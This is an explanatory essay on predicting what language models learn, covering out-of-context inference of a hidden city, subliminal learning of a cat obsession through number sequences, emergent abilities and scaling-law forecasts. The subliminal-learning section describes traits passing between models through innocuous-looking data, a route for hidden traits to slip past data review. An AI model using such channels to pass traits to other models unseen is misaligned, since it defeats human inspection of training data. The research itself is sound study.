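Even someone who read all the training data could miss what a model learns by combining documents. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements of the distance between known cities and an unknown city, which they identified only by a code. Afterwards, the model could identify the unknown city as Paris without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

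The distances determine the answer. If a city is about 340 kilometers from London, it lies on a circle around London. If it is also 880 kilometers from Berlin, at most two points on that circle remain, and if it is 1,100 kilometers from Rome, only Paris remains. But no single statement contains this conclusion, so searching the training data for "Paris" wouldn't find it.

In another experiment, each training example gave the result of a single coin flip, and the model could later state whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could sometimes describe the function that connected them. This ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns. The researchers fine-tuned the models on many examples of a single hidden fact. In ordinary pretraining, the relevant facts may be scattered among trillions of tokens about other things, which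 probably makes such conclusions harder to learn.

Predicting what a model could infer this way would require considering combinations of documents as well as single ones. A billion documents form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and pairs would not be enough to identify Paris, which takes three distances.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a "teacher" model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned only on these numbers becomes obsessed with cats too. The effect generally requires the student and teacher to start from the same base model, so the numbers don't encode the trait in a way that any model could learn.

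*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is fragile and depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weaker at low and high ones. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. It also depended on context, since a student trained with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" didn't show the trait when tested without that instruction.

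If this is right, the effect is probably less of a concern for ordinary pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters. But the effect shows that people can't always tell what a model will learn by reading its training data, even when the data contains only numbers. People also had to ask the student model about cats to detect the change.

### Were sudden abilities an illusion?

Some researchers have tried to forecast abilities from a model's size, computing power or loss, without examining its training text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such forecasts would often fail. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

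In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the way researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

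| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

If $p$ rises steadily as models grow, the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Someone who measured $p$ could have predicted the improvement.

This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother measures remove some jumps but leave others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can split into a group that learns the task and a group that doesn't. The average over many runs then improves gradually, even though each run either succeeds or fails.

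### What researchers can forecast now

Forecasts of task scores are still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict larger models' scores from smaller models' pretraining losses. Only 39% of cases closely fitted the expected linear trend, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes predicting task performance reliably as an unsolved problem.

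Forecasts work better under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes research in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute. In practice, sudden improvements, noisy scores and differences in how developers train their models often break this pattern. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions for versions of two Llama 2 models when the formula also included the length of the prompt. All these forecasts are for tasks that someone had already chosen and written tests for.

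Liu and colleagues came closer to forecasting a model's performance on a task without testing the model on it. For each task, they averaged a model's activations on the task's prompts to get a list of numbers that represents the task. Tasks with similar lists tended to improve at similar times during training. The researchers used this similarity to predict the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in a task's scores during training, depending on the model. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the predictions were almost perfect for translating a French word into English and capitalizing it, but much worse for translating from English into French and capitalizing the result.

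The researchers still had to write prompts for the combined task, and they used only activations from prompts that the model answered correctly. They also left out tasks whose scores barely changed, mostly chains that involved reversed words and that models never learned. The method therefore can't forecast when a model will learn a task that it has never performed correctly.
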